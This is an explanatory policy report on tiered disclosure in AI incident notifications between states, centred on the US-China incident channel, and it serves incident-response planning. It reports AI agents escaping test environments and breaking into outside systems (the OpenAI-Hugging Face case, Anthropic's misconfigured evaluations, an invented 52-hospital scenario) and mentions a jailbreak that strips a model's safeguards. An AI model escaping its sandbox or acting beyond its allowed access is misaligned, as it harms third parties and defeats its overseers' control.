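# Tiered Disclosure in International AI Incident Notifications

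## What an AI incident notification is, and why its detail is divided

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. This includes a criminal's use of a system that works as its developer intended. The definition covers threatened harm because a warning is most useful before the damage happens. An AI incident notification is a message from one government to another, or to an international body, reporting that such an event has happened or is under way. The originator is the state or body that issues the information and sets the limits on passing it on.

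Governments have reason to send such messages because AI systems are rarely used in only one country. Banks and power companies in a dozen countries may run the same model, so a fault that engineers find in one country is likely to exist in the others. The government that learns of the fault first has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and how soon. Tiered disclosure is one way of deciding. The originator prepares several accounts of the incident, each with a different level of detail for a different group of recipients. A tier is one such group together with the detail it receives.

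### How notification differs from sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief published in May 2026, distinguishes between several activities that resemble notification and that discussions of AI safety often conflate. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, these companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another.

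The Forum defines information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society that doesn't need a particular event to trigger it. For example, a developer shares information when it briefs an agency on weaknesses its own testers have found in a model, even if nobody has yet exploited them. The exchange runs in more than one direction and depends heavily on trust. The Forum argues that its value falls quickly once participants fear that their disclosures will lead to a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or a lawsuit.

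In incident reporting, a company formally notifies a designated authority within a set period after an event meets defined criteria, usually because a law, regulation or agreement requires it. The information flows one way, and the authority wants it for oversight. Incident response is the work of containing the incident, limiting its effects and recovering from it. The affected developer's technical, legal and security teams lead that work in real time, and in serious cases forensic consultants or government agencies join them.

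A notification between states most resembles reporting, though it does not fit neatly under any of these headings. As with reporting, an event triggers it and a designated office has to receive it. But reporting as the Forum describes it runs from a company to an authority that can usually compel it, and no state has that authority over another. The United States and China cannot fine each other for a late notice. A channel between them depends on each side expecting the other to use it too. Voluntary sharing depends on the same expectation and has the same weakness, since a government will send less if it expects the recipient to use the message against it. The recipient wants the message so that it can respond, by disconnecting a system or warning the people who operate it, and will judge the notification by how much it helps with that.

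The Forum was writing about companies and regulators, but several of its warnings apply by analogy to states. Reporting deadlines often assume that the root cause is already known, and the Forum expects such deadlines to produce premature and unreliable reports. A government that waits to find the root cause may well alert its neighbours too late, so an early notification has to be useful without it. The Forum also wants near misses and other minor precursors to be shared voluntarily, because very broad reporting duties produce so many trivial reports that serious ones are hard to find. And a duty to report does not by itself enable the recipient to act on the report. The Forum's members are also the firms that would have to report, which gives them an interest in narrow definitions.

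### Why the same facts protect and endanger

Suppose a criminal finds a prompt that makes a widely used model drop its safeguards and help break into payment systems. Another government whose banks use the model needs to know which product and version the criminal exploited, how the misuse appears in bank records, how much harm it has done and which countermeasure has worked so far. The exact prompt would also be useful to that government, since its engineers could test their own systems with it in minutes, but it would be just as useful to anyone else who obtained the notification and wanted to repeat the break-in. Hazardous detail is information like this, which would help someone repeat or worsen the incident.

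Rivalry between states makes the difficulty worse. A full account of the payment case would show what the model can do once its safeguards are gone, and probably also how the developer's staff noticed the misuse, and hence what their monitoring covers and misses. An honest warning could therefore give a rival government information that its intelligence services would otherwise have to work to obtain. This is a current concern between the United States and China, the two countries that most recently agreed to warn each other. In remarks that Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. An official who holds that view would likely hesitate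 to send Beijing a description of how an American model failed.

Tiers can ease this conflict because the facts that protect people are partly different from the facts that help an imitator. A bank can watch for a suspicious pattern of payments, or switch a product off, without knowing which words triggered the model's behavior. But some protective steps depend on the cause. An engineer, for example, cannot confirm that a repair works without something to test it against. An attentive reader can also infer from even a bare list of symptoms that a certain kind of attack is possible. And a government that receives symptoms without a cause cannot check the account and may suspect the originator of hiding a fault of its own. A restricted tier for vetted experts is meant for cases where someone outside the originating state needs to know the cause.

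Detail is also divided because readers need different information, which would be true even among close allies. A forensic engineer and a member of the public, for example, cannot make good use of the same document. The Forum observes that vague mandates lead both to over-sharing, in which material arrives without context or clear relevance to any decision, and to under-sharing, in which the people who most need a fact never get it because nobody has designated them to receive it.

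The usual division has three tiers.

| Tier | Recipient | Purpose | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | To let people protect themselves and to limit rumour | That an incident has happened, whom it affects, what to do |
| Symptom and impact report | Other governments | To let them look for the same trouble at home and contain it | What observers see, where, how bad it is and what to do, without how it was caused |
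| Technical annex | Vetted experts only | To establish the cause and to test a repair | Cause, evidence and technical detail, including hazardous detail |

### The channel between the United States and China

A channel between two governments would mainly carry the second of these documents, and perhaps instructions for obtaining the third. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up such a channel, but the public record of that agreement is short.

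*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that the two sides had already agreed that weekend to a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline, intended to bring them to a common view of risks such as runaway AI agents. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson confirmed on 24 September that a first dialogue on AI had taken place within the two countries' regular trade consultations. The reported remarks include nothing about an incident channel.

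The agreement came out of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", has three sentences and is reproduced in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Two of them create a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next exchange promised by November. The third records an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

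The Chinese text is also brief. CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists eight outcomes of the visit, and the seventh covers both the dialogue and the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official English versions from both governments, which match almost word for word, except that the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents" where the White House wrote "SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "SI" as another word for AI, so the two terms probably mean the same thing. But neither government defined its term, so anyone who drafts operating rules will have to define it.

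Two days after the texts appeared, a foreign reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether the arrangement reflected the American preference for a narrow warning mechanism over the broader multilateral approach China had favoured. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking with the United States, including through the new dialogue. Sputnik's report of the exchange, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), includes no operating details from him.

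Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to Reuters' summary in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, which in the Forum's terms is information sharing and separate from the channel. He added that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

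Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel or say whether the dialogue due that month had met. When Bessent described the results on American television the next day, he stressed an agreement that humans must take part in major military decisions, and the AsiaOne report of the interview includes no comment from him on the channel. The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed chips and export controls among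 the large disputes still unresolved.

By early December, neither government appears to have published anything further on how the channel will work. The largest gap is what should trigger its use. The September texts refer to "incidents" without qualification, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which ones would justify using the channel. Reports of Bessent's November speech include the word "serious", which narrows the range a little, but two governments could easily disagree about what is serious, especially when the incident embarrasses one of them.

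No official text says which office on either side will staff the channel. The only clue is that the Treasury and China's trade negotiators handled the early talks, and the Commerce Ministry placed the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations. Trade officials can negotiate a channel, but it is unclear whether they could receive a technical alert at night and get it to the right engineers. Some journalists have likened the arrangement to the Cold War "red telephone", but neither government has said whether it will be a telephone line, a written message system or a list of contacts.

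The official texts also do not specify what a message must contain or how soon after an incident it must be sent. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary from early October, treated both questions as unsettled. There is also no rule on handling, meaning what the recipient may do with a message. An American official who sent a warning today would have no published assurance about whether Beijing may pass it to Chinese AI companies or the armed forces, and a Chinese official would be in the same position.

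According to the Chinese readout, the two armed forces also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The readout does not specify which of the two channels would carry news of an incident in a military AI system. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the one-page readout "light on details". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

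## Who would be told what under current proposals

Neither government has published rules for the new channel, so most detailed proposals for what it might carry come from researchers. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argued for such a channel before the agreement, a few weeks after American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva. Under later proposals, one government would generally send the other a short factual account of the incident. They differ on how serious an incident must be before a government sends that account, and on whether companies, other countries or the public should also hear about the incident.

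### The IAPS channel

The fullest proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank whose researchers published a preview of their work after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, proposes a dedicated line that both governments would use voluntarily for urgent notices.

Their threshold is high. They count as an incident only a single event, whether a malfunction, a compromise, a misuse or some unexpected behaviour, that puts lives or property in enough danger to call for an urgent response on a large scale. A model that slowly gets worse at its job falls outside the definition. The theft and uncontrolled spread of a leading model's weights falls inside it. (The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.)

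The channel would carry factual, technical information. Karson and Koh rule out attribution (claims about who was responsible), intelligence exchange, and arguments over AI policy. They would use other channels for clear cases of one state attacking another. These exclusions make a message easier to approve, because an official who reports a malfunction does not have to accuse anyone. But the exclusions are hard to apply in the first hours of an attack, when investigators often cannot tell a criminal group from an intelligence service. If American officials normally reported AI-driven intrusions but withheld a report because they suspected a Chinese agency, Beijing could infer the suspicion.

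Karson and Koh want diplomats and technical staff at both ends of the line. One arrangement they describe pairs the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Chinese counterparts would be the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. The two sides would exchange routine messages to keep the line working for when it is needed.

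The preview has no rule on who else may read a notification. This matters particularly in Beijing because the CAC is both a state body and an organ of the Communist Party. Karson and Koh would involve it only in its state capacity, but the same staff serve both roles, and it is hard to see how an American sender could tell whether they had passed a message to the Party.

One proposal for a channel between two governments includes a "three-tier framework", which could be confused with tiered disclosure. Its tiers determine when the governments use the channel and how it works in each case. The framework builds on the Frontier Model Forum's division between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, so one tier probably covers routine exchange and another covers urgent notices. In every tier, the recipient is the other government.

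In tiered disclosure, by contrast, the tiers are groups of readers. If criminals stole a model's weights, an official following the IAPS framework would ask whether the theft was urgent enough for a notification. An official preparing a tiered disclosure would already have decided to send one, and would decide which facts should go to Beijing, which to vetted experts and which to the public. A channel could use both schemes, but its operating rules would need a different name for each.

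IAPS published a broader plan in September 2026, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Karson Elmgren, who is also the preview's first author. It would place notification inside a standing dialogue. The two countries would use the dialogue to develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, establish notification procedures, and consult after an incident to review it. The plan is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can keep such meetings going when the scope stays narrow and both see some value in attending.

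Under this plan, the two governments would work out the notification procedures between themselves. That takes longer than adopting a template, but officials who have already agreed on what "loss of control" means can write a shorter message and expect the recipient to understand it. The review afterwards is also a good time to explain the cause, which an early warning usually has to leave out.

The plan includes people the preview left out. Its subgroups would include company representatives and both military and civilian cybersecurity representatives. Existing defence channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous vessel colliding with another ship.

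### A 48-hour deadline and a model card

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a much shorter paper, gives the numbers that IAPS avoids. It is undated but probably predates the present talks, because it refers to the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was called until 2025.

Governments would report an incident if an AI system caused death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. They would send the report through existing secure national contact points within 48 hours. It would be a short summary with a model card, the nature of the failure, whether it had been contained, its impact and the follow-up measures.

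The thresholds are low. A driverless taxi that badly hurt two passengers would qualify, as would a fraud that cost one company a quarter of a million dollars. If a government received every such case, trivial reports would soon make serious ones harder to notice, as the Forum warned. The deadline is also counted from the incident rather than its discovery, so a government that learned of a breach on the third day would already be late.

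A model card is a developer's description of a model's purpose, testing and known limits. If the model is on sale, the card is usually public already, and it helps the recipient establish whether its own banks use the same system. If a company still uses the model only internally, the card could give rivals the information they want. The entry for the nature of the failure is harder to handle, because it could include both "The model ignored its limit on payments" and the exact prompt that made it do so, and only the prompt is hazardous detail. The proposal has a single summary for all readers, so whoever fills it in has to separate the two without guidance.

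Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, on the reasoning that governments would otherwise withhold reports for fear of retaliation. A joint working group of developers from both countries would then review the reports.

### Disclosure beyond the two governments

Explicit support for tiered disclosure is easier to find in the neighbouring field of risk modelling, which estimates how harms could occur and how likely they are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that progress in the field would depend partly on "transparent and tiered disclosure". The paper covers assessing risks in advance, chiefly those from AI-assisted cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and does not discuss warnings between states.

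A risk model could help someone with bad intentions in much the same way that a full account of an incident could help an imitator. It can lay out an attack as a chain of steps, with an estimate of how likely the attacker is to get past each one. A reader could use this to find the step where help from an AI system matters most.

In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham undertook to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Under one of them, governments and the public would be told about the risks, and developers would disclose what they know and report incidents quickly. The others concern human control, independent checks and beneficial use.

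The announcement contains no deadline or threshold for these reports, and it does not specify whether the public would learn of individual incidents or only of risks in general. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

A cybersecurity bill now before the British Parliament would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, whether or not AI played a part. Ministers want international agreement before a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

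Burnham also said in the announcement, before investigators had finished their work, that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it. A foreign official would learn from this that Britain suspected AI, but would find nothing to help look for the same attack at home.

| Proposal | Recipients | Content | Trigger | Confidentiality |
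|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karson and Koh | The other government's diplomats and technical staff | Factual, technical information without attribution | Danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response | No rule on passing messages on |
| The 48-hour proposal | The other government, then a joint group of developers | Model card, failure, containment, impact, follow-up | More than one person seriously harmed, losses above $200,000, or over an hour's disruption of critical infrastructure | Confidential |
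| Manchester Compact | Governments and the public | Risks and incidents, detail unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified, with an emphasis on openness |

A recent case shows how much the notification triggers differ. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish open models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) adds that the agents reportedly escaped during testing and that a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain them. Chinese companies publish models on Hugging Face, so Beijing had reason to want a prompt warning.

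It probably would not have received one under Karson and Koh's definition, which requires danger on a large scale. The 48-hour proposal might have covered the case because of the clean-up cost alone. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, would clearly include it. Xiao's list of matters to communicate about includes unexpected behaviour by advanced models, along with major AI-enabled cyber events, failures in critical infrastructure and AI vulnerabilities.

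Treasury Secretary Bessent's description in November differs from all of these. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), either government could alert the other to a serious incident involving "its models". If "its" refers to the government sending the alert, the channel would not cover a case in which an American agency caught criminals using a Chinese model, even though the Chinese developer might be best placed to stop them.

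### Doubts about any such channel

Some analysts thought even a crisis mechanism was too ambitious. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings commentary from July, recommended a regular exchange between technical experts, without bargaining, a treaty or even an attempt to agree on shared norms. At most, each side might promise to contact the other between meetings when something urgent happened.

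The governments went a little further in September by agreeing to a channel. But the September texts contain no red lines, while the mechanism that MacCarthy and Schonander rejected included agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and military escalation. The arrangement so far is close to the modest version that MacCarthy and Schonander wanted.

People who have taken part in official talks have similarly low expectations. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a poll in which former participants in US-China government dialogues, and a second group from unofficial talks on AI safety, rated twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics, one of them nuclear risk, above 50 per cent for feasibility.

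Another objection concerns staffing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand advanced models tend not to be the people with power. Without agencies that can evaluate a model and carry out a decision, endorsement by two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process".

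Neither the United States nor China has an evaluator with clear authority. CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the American government, but it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. China divides responsibility among regulators, ministries, security services and the armed forces.

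A notification has at least two readers in the receiving government, an engineer who can judge it and an official who can act on it, and they may work in different agencies. If only the engineer can understand it, the government won't act until someone has explained it to the official.

Secrecy further limits what a notification can include. Under a US executive order of June 2026, security agencies will use a classified benchmark to judge the cyber capabilities of new models, because published thresholds could reveal what the United States can do in attack and defence. An official who cited a model's result on that benchmark to explain an incident to Beijing would be disclosing classified information.

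The Brookings and Asia Society analyses draw different lessons from the Geneva talks of May 2024. In the Brookings analysis, MacCarthy and Schonander blame mismatched delegations, with Washington sending technical experts and Beijing sending political and foreign-policy officials, and say the conversation drifted towards trade. In the Asia Society's account, the American side also relied on generalists, drawn from the National Security Council and the diplomatic service, with no technically capable institution behind them, and the arrangement did not survive the change of president. Better-matched delegations would help a great deal if MacCarthy and Schonander are right, but if the Asia Society is right, a channel needs permanent technical staff who stay when the administration changes.

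The analysts whom Lim and Kok interviewed disagree about whether the two countries must build trust first. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, expects substantive progress only after they have built trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks a notification system does not require strategic trust, only that both countries acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. Named contacts and agreed classifications could help officials establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Xiao shares a more cautious version of Sun's view and would begin with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, leaving a fuller mechanism until the dialogue matures.

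Even this could be hard, as an episode Xiao describes suggests. Staff at the China National Vulnerability Database identified what they called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude. An incident channel might carry this sort of report about a flaw in a widely used model, but Xiao cites the episode as an example of the distrust between the two countries.

Earlier hotlines have a poor record. Karson and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A separate military line, the Defense Telephone Link, went unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. Calls on it also require 48 hours' notice.

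Their remedy is to use civilian agencies and keep the line in regular use. But the Beijing-Washington hotline connects the two leaders, so it is not clear that keeping the armed forces out would have helped in 1999. A written warning might help more, because it arrives even if nobody answers the telephone, and an engineer can read it while the politicians are refusing to speak. The engineer would still need permission to act on it. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the mechanism was easily within reach, and that the question was whether the two countries would use it effectively.

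### Where the proposals conflict

IAPS prefers a bilateral channel because the United States and China lead in advanced AI and two parties have fewer agendas to reconcile. China's official position is that the United Nations should have the main role in governing AI. Chinese scholars also resist the idea of a duopoly. In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun insists that cooperation between the two countries is not meant to create a "G2".

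Chatham House, the London think tank, proposes a partial solution to this dispute. Its researchers judge multilateral forums too slow for an emergency, but think countries can use them beforehand to agree on language and red lines that officials can use in direct contacts. They would start cross-border response teams among allies, whose AI institutes already work together.

That division of labour is sensible, but it does little for third countries. A Brazilian bank may run the same faulty model as an American one, and under a purely bilateral channel Brazil would hear of the fault only if the United States or China chose to pass the warning on. Karson and Koh would allow more participants to join later.

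The bilateral proposals are voluntary, and support in Washington depends on that. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, welcomes crisis channels in *AI Dialogue with China* but warns against any drift towards enforceable limits on American companies. Chinese commentators put more weight on exchange. In *China, US launch AI dialogue*, a survey of Chinese views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes reciprocity the first principle of cooperation and includes incident reporting in it. Under strict reciprocity, one withheld notice could end the exchange. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to share what it knows without waiting for a matching concession.

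The obvious weakness of a voluntary channel is that a government can most easily withhold the incident that embarrasses it most. But each government can compel its own companies to report, and a government that does so at least knows what it is choosing not to send. Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would open the channel anyway because building both domestic systems first might take too long.

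The remaining disagreement centres on companies. Chatham House points out that they control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and Lim and Kok note that the American proposal lacks private-sector involvement. To address this, Karson and Koh would rely on CAISI's existing contacts with developers, Godek and Elmgren would give industry a place in the dialogue, and the Manchester Compact would have developers report incidents themselves.

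Developers will have to supply the facts under any of these arrangements. Letting them read the reports is riskier, and the 48-hour proposal would give them the most access. In its joint working group, engineers from Chinese and American companies would study reports that competitors in the other country had written about their own failures. Companies that expected this would have good reason to tell their own governments less.

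## Sorting the facts of an incident into tiers

Officials can keep hazardous details from people who might misuse them by asking three questions about each fact of an incident. Does this recipient need the fact to act now? Would it help someone repeat the harm? Would it reveal a capability or a weakness in someone's security?

An official can test whether a fact is needed by naming a step the recipient would take that depends on it. If nobody can name one, the fact can wait, even if it is harmless, because every extra line makes an urgent message slower to approve and read. The answer depends on the recipient. A hospital's computer staff need to know which version of a program has failed, while a patient needs to know whether tomorrow's appointment still stands.

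The risk that someone will repeat an incident depends on how much they would learn from the disclosure beyond what is already public. The risk also changes over time, since a flaw is of little use to an attacker once engineers have fixed it everywhere.

The question about capabilities and weaknesses matters most between rivals. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined joint research, but the risks they list apply to incident reports too. Cooperation can help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information about a country's other technology, or give someone a chance to do harm. For example, a joint study of what AI-driven attacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure might require that country to describe the infrastructure to its rival. Bucknall and colleagues add that any protocol for reporting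 AI incidents would have to specify who receives which information.

They also describe a case in which sharing with a rival made sense. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. A fact about an incident may therefore be worth sharing even if it reveals a little sensitive information, provided that sharing it prevents much greater harm.

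### An invented incident at 52 hospitals

Suppose a developer in State A is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own by using other software. The test environment is a group of computers that should have no internet connection, but the software that runs it leaves one route open by default, and the engineer who installed it did not check that setting. The agent gets out through that route and, over nine hours, reschedules and cancels appointments at 40 hospitals in State B and 12 in State C before the developer stops it.

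The developer's engineers find the cause 30 hours after the disruption began. Other developers use the same test software and have the same flaw. They cannot change the setting by hand without breaking the software, so they have to wait until the supplier releases a fix on day 12. Until then, an outsider who knew about the setting could use the open route to get into other test environments and take control of the agents there.

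State A's officials might sort the facts as follows at hour 30.

| Fact | Who needs it now | Help to an imitator | What it reveals | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent under test in State A disrupted scheduling at 52 hospitals for nine hours, and the developer has stopped it | Everyone | None | That the test went wrong | Public summary |
| What hospital staff see: appointments that nobody on the staff moved or cancelled | Hospitals, through their governments | Little | Little | Symptom and impact report |
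| What has worked: disconnecting the scheduling system and restoring bookings from a backup | Hospitals, through their governments | Little | Little | Symptom and impact report |
| Name and version of the scheduling software | Hospitals that use it | Some | A possible weakness in every hospital that uses it | Symptom and impact report |
| Internet addresses from which the agent connected | Officials searching for traces of it | Little | Part of the developer's network | Symptom and impact report |
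| Names of the hospitals | Each hospital's own government | Some | Which hospitals are easy to enter | Symptom and impact report, with a separate list for each government |
| Other test environments may have an open route to the internet | Other developers, through their governments | Some | A weakness that many developers share | Symptom and impact report, as an instruction to disconnect |
| The exact setting | Experts testing the fix | Much | The same weakness, precisely | Technical annex |
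| Full log of the agent's actions | Experts tracing the cause | Much | The agent's abilities and the hospitals' defences | Technical annex, without passwords or patient data |
| The model's scores on tests of hacking ability | Nobody | Little | A capability | None |
| Why the developer's monitoring missed the agent for nine hours | Nobody outside the developer | Much | A weakness in security | None |
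| Name of the engineer | Nobody | None | Nothing useful | None |

The name of the scheduling software is hard to assign to a tier. Hospitals in other countries may use the same program and won't know to check it unless someone tells them it was involved. But if the agent exploited a weakness in the program, disclosing the name would also show criminals which program to attack.

OpenAI faced a similar choice in July 2026, after its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetches software packages for computers without internet access. OpenAI told the program's maker, JFrog, about the flaw privately and at first told the public only what type of program it was (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, on 28 July, it named the program, Artifactory. JFrog says it released a fix for all its customers. The fix protected cloud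 customers directly, but those who ran their own copies had to upgrade.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, observed that Hugging Face's much longer account had not named the program either, and took this as showing why outsiders needed more detail from every company involved. That is fair for researchers, but JFrog's customers could manage without a public announcement because JFrog knew who they were and could write to them. The supplier of the hospitals' scheduling software could do the same, so State A can leave the name out of the public summary without leaving many hospitals uninformed.

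The hospitals' names should also be shared selectively. State B needs its list of 40 and State C its list of 12, but neither needs the other's, and a public list would show criminals where to try next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a real case similar to the invented one. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models, left connected to the internet by a misconfiguration, had entered the systems of real organisations. It wrote to the three organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later without naming them, although it had managed to reach only two of them by then.

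Withholding a victim's name does not always protect the victim. Forlini reports that during the Hugging Face affair, another company, Modal Labs, said OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems. Hugging Face then amended its report to explain that Modal's own infrastructure was intact and that a Modal customer had left an entry point unsecured. State A should expect some hospitals to be in the news within a day, and should have an accurate sentence ready for them.

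Officials can place the cause in a tier more easily if they separate the precaution it calls for from the technical details. Other developers can follow a plain instruction to disconnect their test environments from the internet until further notice without knowing which setting is at fault. The instruction hints at the cause, and it is disruptive, since a developer that disconnects everything may have to stop testing for ten days. But the alternative is to give every reader a precise description of a flaw that nobody can yet repair.

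The log contains both the best evidence of what happened and a working method for getting into a hospital's scheduling system. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript from its three incidents and held back the others to protect the organisations concerned. State A could similarly give the annex's experts an edited log, and add passages when an expert explains why they are needed.

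To protect itself, State B needs to know whether the developer has stopped the agent and whether anyone else has a copy. State A can answer both questions without disclosing the model's scores. State B may well still object to the scores being withheld, because its officials will want to know how dangerous the agent is and may suspect State A of hiding an unusually capable model.

### A rule for the difficult cases

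For many facts, the answers to the three questions conflict. A simple rule can help to weigh them, although it is only illustrative and no government is known to use it. The originator shares a fact with a group when

B > p × L + S

Here B is the harm the group could prevent if it knew the fact, p is the chance that the group leaks it, L is the harm a leak would do, and S is the strategic harm of the group knowing it. B, L and S must be in the same unit, such as money. Strategic harm has no market price, but officials can estimate it by asking how much harm abroad they would accept to keep the fact from the group.

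The exact setting in the hospital case shows how the comparison works, using invented figures. On day 3, State B's developers already have the instruction to disconnect, so giving their government the setting would only help them check whether they have the flaw, which might prevent $2 million of harm. There is a 10 per cent chance of a leak, which would do $60 million of harm because an attacker could try the open route at every developer that uses the software. The strategic cost is $1 million. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × $60 million + $1 million = $7 million, which is more than $2 million, so State A withholds the setting.

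The experts who read the annex would gain much more, because they could test the supplier's fix and perhaps prevent a faulty one. Far fewer people would read the annex, so a leak is also less likely.

| Group and date | B | p | L | S | p × L + S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted experts, day 3 | 20 | 2% | 60 | 1 | 2.2 | Share |
| State B's government, day 3 | 2 | 10% | 60 | 1 | 7 | Withhold |
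| State B's government, day 16 | 2 | 10% | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | Share |
| The public, day 16 | 4 | 100% | 5 | 1 | 6 | Withhold |

By day 16 most developers have installed the fix, and the harm from a leak has fallen to $5 million. This is enough to change the decision for State B but not to justify publication, because an attacker is effectively certain to see a published fact. Some developers will still be exposed, and attackers can act quickly. Digital Today reports that attackers used a flaw in a tool for building AI agents within 20 hours of its disclosure.

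The officials do not need to agree on an exact figure for the harm from a leak. With the other figures for State B fixed, they should share the setting whenever that harm is below (2 − 1) ÷ 0.1, or $10 million. They should therefore withhold it whether they estimate the harm at $40 million or $60 million.

The rule has several weaknesses. B must count only the harm that a fact prevents beyond what the recipient can already prevent, and it is easy to overestimate B by treating each fact as the only one in the message. Facts can also reveal more together than separately. The name of a program and the date of its next update may each be harmless, but together they may lead an attacker to the flaw, so someone should read each tier as a whole before sending it. If attackers already know about the flaw, L is small and withholding achieves much less, since it mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

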